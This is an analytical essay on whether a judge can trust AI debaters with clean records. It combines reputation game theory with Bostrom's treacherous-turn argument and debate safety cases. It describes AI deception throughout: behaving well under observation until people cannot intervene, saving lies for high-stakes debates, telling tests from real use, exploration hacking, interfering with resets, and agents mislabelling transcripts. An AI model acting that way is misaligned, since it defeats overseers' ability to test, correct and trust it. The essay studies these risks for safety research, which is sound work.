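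The seller in this model usually gains nothing by building up a reputation and then exploiting it. When the score adjusts slowly, no such cycle earns more than keeping the score at one well-chosen level. Simulations by Arcaklioglu and Eksin show an exception when demand is seasonal, because the seller can build up its score in quiet periods and exploit it in busy ones. A decisive debate resembles a short, very busy season, so a debater may have the same incentive to build up trust beforehand and exploit it then.

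### Why reputations wear out

The slow decline of the liar in the 90% example reflects a more general result. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies a long-lived player whose opponents see only a noisy sign of what it did. Each sign could follow either good or bad conduct, but good signs are more likely after good conduct. The paper proves that the player can't permanently keep a reputation for conduct it would not choose in a single encounter, and that its opponents eventually learn what type it is.

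A strategic player must misbehave at least some of the time. If its opponents were certain that even a strategic player would behave well today, they would treat a bad sign as noise and wouldn't change their opinion of the player. But if a bad sign wouldn't hurt the player, it would have no reason to behave well today. Because a strategic player sometimes misbehaves, the signs carry some information about a player's type, and this information accumulates over enough encounters.

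An excellent reputation makes the problem worse. When opponents have almost made up their minds about a player, one more sign barely changes their opinion, so a small lapse does the player almost no harm. After many small lapses, though, the player eventually loses the reputation.

This finding is compatible with the favourable result, which *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) extends to noisy observation, because the two concern different stretches of time. The favourable result concerns the player's average payoff as calculated at the start, with later encounters counting for less. Cripps and colleagues hold the player's patience fixed and look at the distant future, which adds little to that average. A patient player can therefore get nearly the full value of a good reputation and still lose it in the end. This is a problem for a judge if the decisive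 debate comes late, when the reputation may already be gone.

*Dynamic Deception* (Anderson and Smith, 2013) studies how quickly an informed player uses up its advantage when the two sides' interests are directly opposed. In one example, an army prepares to invade at one of two places while the defender relies on unreliable reports of its movements. The attacker moves resources to its better site gradually because each move reveals some information. The noisier the reports, the closer the attacker comes to acting as if only the present mattered.

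Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations last only if uncertainty about the player is continually renewed, as when a firm's management may change without customers noticing. Opponents then never become certain about the player, so it has to keep proving itself. A developer who keeps retraining an AI debater would create plenty of this uncertainty. Retraining makes an old record less informative, but it also gives the judge a reason to keep reacting to new evidence.

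### Honest advisers who hold back the truth

Models with an honest type usually assume that this type tells the truth. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) drops this assumption and finds that an adviser with good intentions may lie to protect her reputation. Morris imagines a social scientist advising a policymaker. She is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policymaker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. If she cares enough about those subjects, she will recommend affirmative action.

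In the formal version, the right decision depends on whether a fact is 0 or 1, each equally likely. A good adviser wants what the decision-maker wants, while a biased one always pushes towards 1. Suppose advisers' information is right 90% of the time and the decision-maker is 80% sure that the adviser is good. In the last period nobody has a reputation to protect, so the good adviser reports what she believes and the biased one always reports 1. The decision-maker then believes a report of 1 is 77% likely to be right. If the decision-maker were certain that the adviser was good, that figure would be 90%, so even a good adviser benefits from a better reputation.

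Now suppose that advisers behaved in the same way one period earlier. A report of 0, even a wrong one, would prove the adviser good, because a biased adviser never reports 0. A report of 1 would lower the probability that she is good from 80% to 78% if it proved right, and to 29% if it proved wrong. The good adviser is therefore tempted to report 0 when she believes the answer is 1. If the later decision is sufficiently more important than the current one, the first report carries no information in any equilibrium.

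An honest AI debater could face a similar problem if it correctly believes that some restriction on AI systems is unnecessary. Judges would expect a dishonest system to argue for fewer restrictions too, so telling the truth could lose the debater trust that it needs in later debates. The debater might decide that a small lie now would serve the judge better in the long run.

Morris distinguishes three effects of letting a decision-maker remember earlier advice: it makes biased advisers behave better, helps reveal who they are, and discourages good advisers from being frank. Any of the three can outweigh the others. The decision-maker would sometimes do better to promise in advance to forget the advice.

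### Judges with short memories

Pei's 2022 paper gives a case in which a short memory helps those judging a reputation. A seller meets a series of customers who know only how many times it made high and low effort in the last K periods. They don't know the order, or how long the seller has been in business. A patient seller can secure close to its commitment payoff even if K is 1. Customers are also guaranteed close to their best possible payoff, but only if K is below a certain limit.

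The limit exists because a long memory makes each lapse look less serious. Suppose a strategic seller puts in low effort once every K periods. A customer who sees one lapse in the record knows the seller isn't the committed type, but puts the chance of a lapse today at only about 1/K. If K is 20, the chance is about 5%, and the customer will probably trust the seller anyway. Nobody punishes the lapse, so the seller has no reason to stop. If K is 2, the chance is about 50%, and customers may well stay away.

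This result probably doesn't carry over to lying, because Pei assumes that good conduct costs the seller less when customers are trusting. But a speaker usually gains more from lying when the judge is trusting, as in Ettinger and Jehiel's game. Pei contrasts the result with an earlier model by Liu and Skrzypacz, in which good conduct costs more when customers are trusting, and customers know the exact order of recent actions. In that model, sellers repeatedly build up a reputation and then exploit it.

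*Fooling Some of the People Some of the Time* (Mell, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion with much less sophisticated listeners. Each newcomer hears about one randomly chosen past action and expects the long-lived player to repeat it. If betrayal becomes more tempting as trust grows, a moderately patient player builds its reputation up to a cut-off and betrays whenever its reputation is above that level, so its reputation stays near the cut-off indefinitely. If betrayal becomes less tempting as trust grows, the player ends up with either a spotless reputation or none at all.

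Mell also lets a publicist influence which past actions newcomers hear about. Patient players then behave worse, because they need fewer good deeds to keep people's trust. Impatient players behave better, because building a good reputation now takes little enough effort to be worthwhile. A debater that could choose which of its past debates to show the judge would have the same advantage as Mell's patient player.

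### How large a prize is too large

These models differ in many ways, but a speaker's decision about a single lie always comes down to comparing an immediate gain with the future value of being trusted. Suppose trust is worth v per debate to a truthful debater, compared with what it would earn as an exposed liar. A lie would bring a one-time gain of G, after which the judge would discover it and never trust the debater again. The debater would lose v in every later debate, which is worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, or δv/(1 − δ) in total. It does better to stay honest if

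G < δv/(1 − δ).

With v = 1 and δ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 19. The discount factor can also be read as the probability of another debate, in which case an average of 19 more debates would follow. The debater would turn down a lie that gained it 10 but not one that gained it 50. It would turn down the second lie only if δ were above about 0.98. A debater that gives no weight to future debates has a δ of zero and would tell any lie that gained it something.

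The limit falls in proportion to the share of lies the judge discovers. If the judge discovers only half of all lies, the debater in this example would lie for any gain above 9.5. Mistakes by honest debaters lower the limit further, because a judge who wants to keep using honest debaters can't abandon every debater that makes a false claim.

Forgiveness also lowers the limit, from 19 to about 7.6 if the judge always discovers the lie but trusts the debater again after ten debates. The judge may find it hard not to forgive. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) deals with a listener who has only one expert and threatens never to believe that expert again after a lie. Permanent distrust would hurt them both, so after a lie they have reason to agree on a fresh start. An expert who foresees this has less to fear from lying. If the two can always renegotiate, the listener's payoff stays clearly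 below the best it could be if the threat were certain to be carried out.

The value of v matters as much as the length of the future. In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, v is negative, so a longer future makes the sender less willing to wait. For a debater that benefits from staying in use, v is positive, and patience favours honesty unless G is too large.

The inequality also assumes that the debater will still need the judge's trust after lying. If one successful lie could end that need, the debater would lose nothing by being exposed, and even the prospect of many more debates would give it no reason to stay honest.

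## The treacherous-turn argument and what a clean record can prove

Before anyone proposed AI debate, writers on AI risk worried about systems that might one day stop needing people's trust. In what they call a treacherous turn, a system whose aims differ from people's behaves well while people could stop it, then acts on those aims once they can't. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats this as a question of trust and illustrates it with King Lear, who divides his kingdom according to how much his daughters say they love him. The two elder daughters flatter him while he still has land to give and turn on him afterwards.

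### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In an excerpt published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines AI systems gradually taking over trains, cars and military vehicles. There are accidents at first, but smarter systems have fewer of them, so people conclude from good data that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is". A research group then tests a far more general system in a closed environment. Its behaviour becomes more reassuring as its intelligence grows, so the group releases it, and disaster follows.

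Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, quotes the passage with the reasoning behind this story. It has five steps:

1. Developers plan to watch an AI where it can do little harm, and to release it only if it behaves well.
2. An unfriendly AI that is intelligent enough will realise that it can achieve more of its aims after release.
3. It therefore behaves well under observation, as a friendly AI would.
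4. Good behaviour under observation cannot tell the developers which kind of AI they have.
5. The unfriendly AI reveals its aims only when discovery no longer matters, because people have become too weak to stop it.

The same steps apply to a judge who watches a debater through many routine debates before relying on it in a decisive one.

Bostrom warns against reading the treacherous turn too narrowly, and two of his variations matter for debate. In one, the AI doesn't mind being shut down, because it expects its developers to build a successor with similar aims. It might even malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers who examine it, so that they trust the next system more. A debater like this would be hard to deter with the threat of exposure.

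The other variation involves no pretence at first. An AI that aims to make its project's sponsor happy does so by giving useful answers and earning money, until it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Similarly, a debater that only wants to win might tell the truth for years because telling the truth wins debates. It would lie the first time it found a lie that the judge would believe and the opponent couldn't refute. Its record of honesty would be accurate but a poor guide to how it would behave in that debate.

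### A record that leaves the judge where it started

If a liar never lies in a routine debate, q = 1 in Bayes' rule, and a clean record of any length leaves the probability of honesty at the judge's starting estimate, π. So the treacherous-turn argument alone gives the judge no reason to think a debater is more likely to be dishonest. Bostrom needs other premises to show that, chiefly that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that many goals give an AI reason to acquire resources people need.

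Kaur (2026) makes the same point by measuring evidence in bits in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a test draws harmful behaviour from an unsafe system with probability q₁ and from a safe one with probability q₀. Each clean result then provides |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]| bits of evidence. If the rates are 90% for the unsafe system and 10% for the safe one, a clean result provides 3.17 bits. On a simple benchmark where the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. In routine debates, the rates are zero for both treacherous and honest debaters, so clean results provide no evidence. To tell them apart, the judge needs debates in which they would behave differently.

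The legal scholar John Danaher (2015) thinks this reasoning may prove too much. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, he compares Bostrom to theologians who argue that suffering may only seem pointless, because God could have reasons beyond human understanding. Both deny that people can infer how things are from how they seem. If nobody can infer safety from safe behaviour, Danaher points out, then IBM's Watson might already be biding its time. He compares this to David Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, a doubt people sensibly ignore in daily life. But he also sees a case that Bostrom is right and that people should be more worried than Bostrom is, and he doesn't choose between the two conclusions.

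The comparison with Hume seems too strong. Hume's doubt applies equally to every regularity, whereas Bostrom distrusts an AI's clean record specifically because the AI benefits from producing it. Bostrom's argument is much weaker for a system that can't plan, or has no aims beyond the task at hand, so it gives little reason to suspect Watson.

### Why an economic liar slips up

Some liars in Ettinger and Jehiel's game lie early, because waiting reduces their gains in routine debates and makes judges more suspicious of clean records.

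A treacherous debater could face both of these pressures and still wait, because its prize is so large. Suppose a thousand routine debates of weight 1 come before a decisive debate of weight one million. Under the approximate formula for that game, the judge's trust in the decisive debate is barely more than 50%. The judge learns almost nothing from the thousand clean debates because nearly every liar waits for the decisive one.

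The two kinds of liar also differ in what happens after the lie. In the economic models, other people can still punish an exposed liar. Customers stop buying, or the judge stops believing, so a liar that values their trust may decide not to lie. Bostrom's AI waits until nobody can punish it. Salonen and Wiberg's job candidate is in nearly the same position in its final term, when the board can no longer refuse to reappoint it. But the board knows which term is the last, whereas Bostrom's AI chooses when to act and people may find out only afterwards.

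Few debates could offer a prize like this. Unlike a question about passport delays, a question about whether a new AI system is safe to run without supervision might offer one, if the new system shared the debater's aims and the developer acted on the answer.

### What 300 clean debates rule out

Statistics can give a judge a guarantee that doesn't depend on guessing a debater's motives, but only if the debater lies at random. If it lies in a share p of debates, the probability that it gets through n of them without lying is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without a complication. By the same rule, 300 clean debates let a judge rule out a lie rate above about 1% with 95% confidence.

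If the judge's record were a random sample of all debates, a debater that lies only in the one decisive debate per thousand would have a 74% chance of telling no lies in 300 debates. The judge would need about 3,000 clean debates to rule out a rate that high. AI debaters might be able to reach that number, since they can debate far more often than surgeons can operate.

But the rule only covers debates drawn in the same way as those in the record. If all 300 were routine, the 1% limit applies only to routine debates, and even three million more of them would provide no evidence about a decisive one. A random sample avoids this problem only if it includes decisive debates and the judge can find out afterwards who was right.

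The lie rate is also a poor measure of harm when some debates matter more than others. Suppose one debate in a thousand matters 1,000 times as much as each of the others. A debater that lies only in that debate is truthful 99.9% of the time but misleads the judge on about half of what is at stake.

Rare lies are hard to rule out even with perfectly representative debates. Kaur considers a system that produces no harmful outputs on a benchmark of 520 prompts. Someone who initially thought its rate of harmful outputs was equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05% would still give the higher rate a 44% chance. If the choice were between one in 100,000 and half that rate, the estimate would hardly move from 50%. Kaur's audit of eight sets of safety tests found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

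*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a partial way around the need for matching samples. Its method puts an upper limit on the chance of a failure that testing hasn't yet revealed, and testers can stop once this limit is low enough. The test cases may differ from those in real use, as long as the testers know how they differ. A judge could do something similar by including decisive debates in the record more often than they occur in real use, then correcting for their true frequency. This would require the judge to recognise decisive debates and have some to include.

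### When no single answer matters much

Another response is to use debate only where one lie can't do much damage. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, defined a "low-stakes" setting in 2021 as one where a few decisions can cause only a little harm. Developers can then keep training a system on the decisions it actually faces. If its behaviour gets worse, they can correct it before the errors do much harm, so they don't have to anticipate every situation where it might misbehave.

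Buhl and colleagues give the mathematical version. Let ρ be the most that can be lost on a single decision, k the delay before retraining, and T the number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the system's total shortfall compared with an aligned one should stay within about ρk√T. For a million decisions worth at most 1 each and a delay of 10, the shortfall is at most 10,000, or 1% of the total, ignoring a constant factor. If a single decision could lose 100, the limit would rise to a million. That is about as much as all the decisions together are worth, so the limit would no longer guarantee anything.

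Buhl and colleagues build their debate safety case on this setting. They imagine an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside a datacentre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked experimental data. A developer would have to defend four claims:

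1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game, so neither could do much better with a different strategy.
2. Near that equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the share of errors below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

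The first claim could fail because of behavior similar to saving a lie. A debater might avoid trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", evidence that the debaters are not passing up much reward, but acknowledge that nobody knows how to get them reliably. One of their ideas is to keep training one debater while holding its opponent fixed. If the opponent's reward doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't holding back.

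For the fourth claim, they assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible and ask how many errors sabotage would take. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and a 0.1% error rate. If errors are independent and sabotage takes ten of them, the chance that a run contains enough is roughly one in ten million. If sabotage takes only one error, the chance is 63%.

A strategic system's errors would not be independent, though. It could make ten errors in one run and none in the next nine, and still average one per run. Resetting the datacentre should make this harder by keeping runs from coordinating. Buhl and colleagues accept that a system might interfere with the reset, or that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike.

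In a high-stakes setting the last two claims fail, because a single error can be unacceptable and retraining after it comes too late. Buhl and colleagues tentatively suggest two responses. First, the developer could apply debate and further training to many candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. This might make the third claim hold, but only part of the fourth. Second, the evidence for the first two claims might support more than those claims require. For example, a method for finding inputs on which a model would behave badly, developed to detect exploration hacking, could also help developers build training data that resembles real use.

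They add that a proven limit on the error rate should, in practice, make people more confident that the system is not badly misaligned. But by Bostrom's argument, a treacherous system would also show a low error rate, so a low rate supports that conclusion only if the proof rests on something other than the system's behaviour in cases it knows are safe to get right.

### Impatient and clumsy liars

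The q = 1 result describes a perfect liar, but real liars may be imperfect. Some might lie too early because they value immediate wins or haven't yet worked out that waiting would serve them better. Bostrom allows for a brief period before an AI understands that it needs to deceive people, though he expects it to hide that discovery quickly.

A long clean record rules out dishonest debaters who sometimes slip, but not those who never do. If π is the share of debaters who are honest at the start and s is the share of dishonest debaters who never slip, even an endless clean record can raise the probability of honesty only to π / (π + (1 − π)s). When half of debaters are honest at the start, this limit is 1 / (1 + s).

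| Share of dishonest debaters who never slip | Highest probability of honesty that a clean record can give |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 1% | 99% |

So a clean record can be strong evidence of honesty if perfectly patient liars are rare. But the judge can't learn s from clean records, because patient liars and honest debaters produce the same ones.

A liar might also fail to recognise the decisive debate, in which case a clean record would be better evidence of honesty. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and uses it 10,000 times if it passes them all. There is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and its goal is to plant security flaws. If it can't distinguish tests from real use and plants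 flaws at a fixed rate of 1%, passing every test cuts the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. If it can distinguish them, it behaves perfectly in the tests, so passing them is no evidence that it is aligned.

If a misaligned assistant can't tell tests from real work, it has to misbehave at the same rate in both, and its best rate is about one time in a thousand. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it plants ten flaws on average in its real work. Passing therefore raises the probability that the assistant is aligned from 50% to only 73%. More tests would hardly change that figure, because a misaligned assistant would misbehave less often to compensate, but they would make each piece of its work safer. A judge could therefore have good reason to trust a debater's next claim while still doubting that the debater is honest.

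That calculation assumes that the assistant gains nothing from behaving well in use. By Kovařík and colleagues' formula, if good behaviour in use is worth even 0.1% as much to it as planting a flaw, its best policy is never to plant one. A debater with some interest in staying in use would therefore be much safer if it couldn't recognise its opportunity, provided that no single opportunity was worth vastly more than the rest.

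Most of this protection can be removed if a misaligned system can sometimes tell tests and real use apart. If real use sometimes contains a sign that no test has, the system can misbehave only when it sees that sign. It will miss some opportunities, but extra tests won't catch it. If instead most tests are recognizable and real use is not, the system's best opportunity comes when it sees no sign of a test. It will misbehave then, and the more realistic tests can catch it.

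The mistakes that help a judge are false alarms, in which a dishonest debater takes a routine debate for the decisive one. A debater that does this in one routine debate in a hundred will probably give itself away over 500 debates. If the rate is only one in 10,000, 500 clean debates raise the probability that a debater is honest from 50% to just 51%.

### Whether training would produce such a liar

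A system can deceive in this way without planning to. Muehlhauser retells a case from about 2001, when the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that evolved by mutation. Ofria wanted to stop them from replicating faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. When he made the test inputs look like normal ones, they evolved to perform speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some got through. Kovařík and colleagues derive the same two strategies, the first for systems that can recognise a test and the second for those that can't. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each family line as the organisms ran.

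In that experiment, deletion directly favoured organisms that hid their speed. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, describes a case where a similar incentive failed. Researchers trained agents in simple environments with rewards that favoured a treacherous turn, but no agent learned to make one. The researchers could easily build in similar behaviour by tampering with the training data or having agents imitate examples. The failure suggests that an incentive to turn treacherous isn't always enough, though small agents in simple settings provide only weak evidence about language models.

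A more hopeful possibility is that thousands of truthful debates would make honesty a habit. People seem to have developed a similar habit. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the standard explanation, which is that a good reputation helps people in repeated dealings, but evolution had trouble producing people who were honest only when their reputation was at stake. A general dislike of lying was easier to evolve, so people sometimes keep promises even when they would benefit from breaking them.

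The supplement argues that AI training is unlikely to stumble on the same shortcut. A system could get all the practical benefits of keeping promises by working out when it is useful to keep them, and a superintelligent system would have no practical reason to keep them, since nobody could punish it. The supplement compares such an AI to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. It accepts that weaker AIs may keep their word, especially after being trained to talk like honourable people, but expects this to fail as they become much more capable.

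This argument is based on how evolution worked, with no experiment to support it, and it depends on training being good at separating cases where honesty is rewarded from cases where it isn't. If all the debates in training reward the truth, a general habit of honesty and a policy of being honest only when it is rewarded would earn the same reward. Which one emerged would then depend on which was easier to learn. The judge's record couldn't show which it was, because both would have produced the same debates.

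A dishonest debater might have no reason to save a lie for later. *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes models that value a high training score for its own sake from models that want it because it helps them get something else. A debater of the first kind that cares only about winning the current debate would lie whenever it expected the lie to win. Only a debater with a goal that extends beyond the current debate has a reason to pass up a winning lie now so that it can tell a more valuable one later.

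## What an opponent and a per-debate reward change

The economic models mostly describe a lone speaker who cares about future trust and keeps one identity. In AI debate, however, an opponent can expose a lie before the verdict, the debater's reward depends on that single verdict, and the two debaters are often copies of one model.

### A reward that ends with the verdict

In the 2018 proposal, the training algorithm rewards each debate separately. A debater that optimizes only this reward has no reason to save a lie for a later debate. But it also has no reason to protect its record, so only the opponent and the judge can keep it from winning with a lie.

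Suppose both debaters choose their own answers, and each has an even chance of winning if both give the right one. If one gives a false answer instead, its opponent has a 40% chance of finding a decisive proof against it, a 50% chance of finding evidence that favours the truth by 5 to 1, and a 10% chance of finding nothing useful. A judge who starts out neutral sides with the liar only when the opponent has found nothing, and then only half the time. Lying therefore wins 5% of the time, compared with 50% for telling the truth.

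If the judge instead starts at 9 to 1 in the liar's favour because of that debater's record, the 5-to-1 evidence no longer changes the verdict, and the lie wins 60% of the time. In this example, a debater that cares only about the current debate will start lying once the judge's trust passes 5 to 1, or about 83%. It told the truth earlier because lies would have lost, and the resulting record now allows a lie to win.

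This debater is less dangerous than a strategic liar in one respect. It tells the first winning lie it finds, probably in a routine debate, and the judge's trust falls again once the lie is exposed. This may not hold if lies are much harder to catch in a decisive debate than in routine ones, because the first winning lie may then come in the decisive debate.

### Where a longer aim could come from

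A developer could directly give a debater an aim that spans many debates by rewarding it for its total score across them. Similar training already exists for other tasks. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), a language model attempts the same task several times with the full transcript of its earlier attempts in view, and its score depends on all the attempts. The task resets each time, so the model can learn from earlier attempts but can't use them to make the task itself easier. A judge that remembers earlier debates would remove that limit, because a debater could earn trust in one debate that helps it in later ones.

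Suppose a lie would raise a debater's chance of winning today by 10 percentage points, but exposure would lower its chance by 2 points in each of the next twenty debates. A debater rewarded separately for each debate would lie. A debater rewarded for the total would tell the truth, because lying would gain it 10 points and lose it 40. It would still lie if that raised its chance today by more than 40 points. Because every win counts the same in training, it would use up judges' trust by lying in debates it would otherwise lose, and these need not be the debates that matter most to people.

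A learner can also develop longer-term aims when every reward is immediate. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns ½ more in the current round than cooperating, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1. The learning algorithm counts only the current reward, so the learner should end up defecting.

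Ordinary learners did. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. Those that cooperated earlier are already benefiting when the outer loop compares them, so the loop is more likely to copy them even though their own algorithm ignores the future.

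In debate, the equivalent of cooperating is telling the truth when a lie would win. The debater loses the current debate but earns trust for the next one. A developer who trains several debaters and keeps the one that wins most over a month is running an outer loop of this kind, whether or not they meant to reward patience.

Some learners cooperated without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, which estimates the average reward that follows each action, and again set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that rarely changes its behaviour mostly cooperates just after it has cooperated, so its cooperation coincides with the high rewards produced by its previous move. With the rewards in this test, cooperating has the higher average reward when more than three quarters of moves repeat the previous one.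 Similarly, a debater that is usually truthful will mostly meet judges who already trust it, and training may credit its truthfulness in the current debate for a win that resulted from its truthfulness in earlier ones.

The learners in these experiments were very small, some with a single adjustable number, and none of them built up a benefit to use at a chosen moment. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that training would produce a strategic liar, but better evidence that rewarding each debate separately doesn't guarantee a debater that ignores later debates.

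Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that one learner's cooperation benefits the next. This brought cooperation down to nearly the normal level in most cases, although it still reached 20% when a population of only ten was compared after every step. It did not work in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster and further. The equivalent for debate would be to rotate debaters among judges who don't share records, so that each debater's successor inherits the trust it has earned, but the model would still benefit if the successor were a copy of it.

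The safety case by Buhl and colleagues relies on retraining during use, which gives earlier debates another way to influence later ones. If the judge remembers debaters, some of the verdicts used for retraining will reflect trust from earlier debates. A lie that wins because of the debater's record then earns the same reward as a sound argument, so retraining makes similar lies more likely, even if no debater plans ahead.

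Finally, a debater may have goals that nobody intended to give it. Rewarding one debate at a time doesn't stop a trained system from caring about what happens afterwards. In simulations reported by Anthropic in 2026, AI agents mislabelled transcripts to shape later outcomes beyond the task they were given, though the agents were not debaters and the scenarios were artificial.

A lasting goal could also be a good one. Debaters usually start out as language models that a developer has already trained for other purposes. Anthropic, for example, says in its constitution for Claude that it wants the model to hold high standards of honesty. A debater that kept such a goal would be honest even when a lie would win. But training it to win debates might weaken the goal, particularly if it often had to defend wrong answers.

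### An honest newcomer against a trusted debater

An opponent protects the judge even from a debater with long-term aims. In the earlier calculation, a debater with a discount factor of 0.95 would turn down any lie that gained it less than 19. If an opponent catches nine lies in ten before the verdict, the debater gets the gain only one time in ten, so it would turn down any lie that gained it less than 190.

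This protection depends on the judge believing the opponent. Suppose an honest newcomer faces a debater with an excellent record, the two give different answers, and one of them is right. Before hearing any arguments, the judge puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of the trusted debater. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the strength of the evidence:

odds that the newcomer is right = (1/9) × (probability of the evidence if the newcomer is right) / (probability of the evidence if the trusted debater is right).

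The newcomer wins only if the result is above 1, so its evidence must be more than nine times as likely if the newcomer is right as if the trusted debater is right.

| How many times likelier the evidence is if the newcomer is right | Newcomer's chance of being right, from even odds | From 9 to 1 against | From 99 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 3% |
| 9 | 90% | 50% | 8% |
| 50 | 98% | 85% | 34% |
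| 100 | 99% | 92% | 50% |

Kovařík and Carey analyse debates in which each argument is an independent piece of evidence. On a log-odds scale, the judge's final belief is the starting belief plus the strongest evidence one side can present in its turns, minus the strongest the other can present. The judge can therefore end a debate early once the losing side could not catch up even with its best remaining arguments.

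With a strong enough record, that point comes before anyone has spoken. If the newcomer has three turns and no argument worth more than 2 to 1, it can shift the judge's odds by at most 8 to 1, so it loses to a 9-to-1 favourite even if the favourite says nothing. With a fourth turn it could shift them by 16 to 1, and the judge would give it a 64% chance of being right.

Giving debaters more turns can stop the judge's starting belief from affecting the verdict. In Kovařík and Carey's basic model, the answer depends on a certain number of facts, and each turn reveals one. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, an honest debater can reveal them all on its own. If there is even one more relevant fact than each debater has turns, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

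Some questions take one side far longer to argue than the other. If a plan is safe only when twenty conditions all hold, a debater who correctly calls it safe must establish all twenty, while the opponent can talk about something else until time runs out. Kovařík and Carey's other hard cases include a judge who changes sides with every new argument, and a liar who raises false problems that each take a turn to answer. These are constructed as worst cases, but they note that such failures could become normal with a biased judge. They suggest that later work study how badly debate goes wrong as a judge's starting belief moves away from the truth.

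A judge can start at 9 to 1 in favor of the trusted debater without being biased. If that debater has been right in nine out of ten disagreements, ignoring the record would lead to more wrong verdicts in routine debates. But the judge would be wrong to assume that the same odds apply to a decisive debate.

How much the record influences the judge also depends on the type of evidence. A test that the judge runs personally, as Kovařík and Carey's model allows, could provide evidence of a thousand to one, which easily overcomes odds of 9 to 1. A bare accusation of lying provides almost no evidence, because an opponent has a reason to make it even if it is false. The record therefore has the most influence when the evidence is suggestive but the judge can't fully check it, such as a summary of a long document or an expert's reading of some data.

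### When the judge trusts a role

A judge may come to trust whichever debater speaks first, without knowing anything about either debater. If Alice chooses her answer before Bob, she can take the best answer, and Bob has to defend another. The better debate works, the more often Alice will be right, and a judge who notices this will start to believe her before hearing the arguments.

Alignment researchers have shown why this is a problem with the example of adding up a list of numbers that is far too long for the judge to add up. In one debate, Alice goes first and gives a false total. Bob gives the true one, splits the list in half and states the sum of each half. He invites Alice to do the same, so that they can narrow their disagreement down to something the judge can check. Alice refuses. She argues that the judge doesn't have time to verify any of these sums and so must decide whom to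 believe, and that the first speaker is usually the honest one. The judge agrees, and Alice wins.

Alice's lie was easy to expose in principle, since Bob knew exactly how. It succeeded because the method needs both debaters to commit to smaller claims, and a trusted debater does better by saying as little as possible. A judge who trusted nobody would do no better, because the transcript would then be just a list of unverified sums. A rule that whoever first says something false loses wouldn't help either, because the safest strategy would then be to make few claims.

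One proposed solution would change how the judge decides. When the debaters disagree about a smaller claim, the debate moves to that claim, and the judge decides only that claim. The judge accepts an unchallenged claim only to the extent that its author could have defended it in the time remaining, so a claim made in the last turn gets no credit for going unchallenged. A debater who supports an answer beats one who doesn't. Under these rules, Alice has to give sums for the two halves or lose.

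This solution deals with Alice's refusal to elaborate, whatever the reason the judge trusts her, provided the judge follows the rules. But a judge who has seen Alice be right several hundred times may find it hard to rule against her just for refusing.

Other proposals try to prevent the judge from trusting a role in the first place:

- **Symmetric roles.** Each debater makes its own case and attacks the other's, so neither is only a critic. If they also answer at the same time, neither has first choice. But two copies of one model will often give the same answer, which leaves nothing to debate. The developer can draw new answers until they differ, or reward variety early in training.
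- **Hidden order.** The debaters still answer one after the other, but the judge isn't told who went first. A debater might reveal it anyway, for instance by arguing that its opponent's answer looks like a slight variation on its own. In a more elaborate version, two systems choose the answers and two others, who don't know the order either, debate them.
- **Assigned positions.** One debater argues for "yes" and the other for "no", so the judge has no reason to favour either in advance. Many useful questions don't have a yes-or-no answer, however, and such debates can turn into arguments about what the question means.

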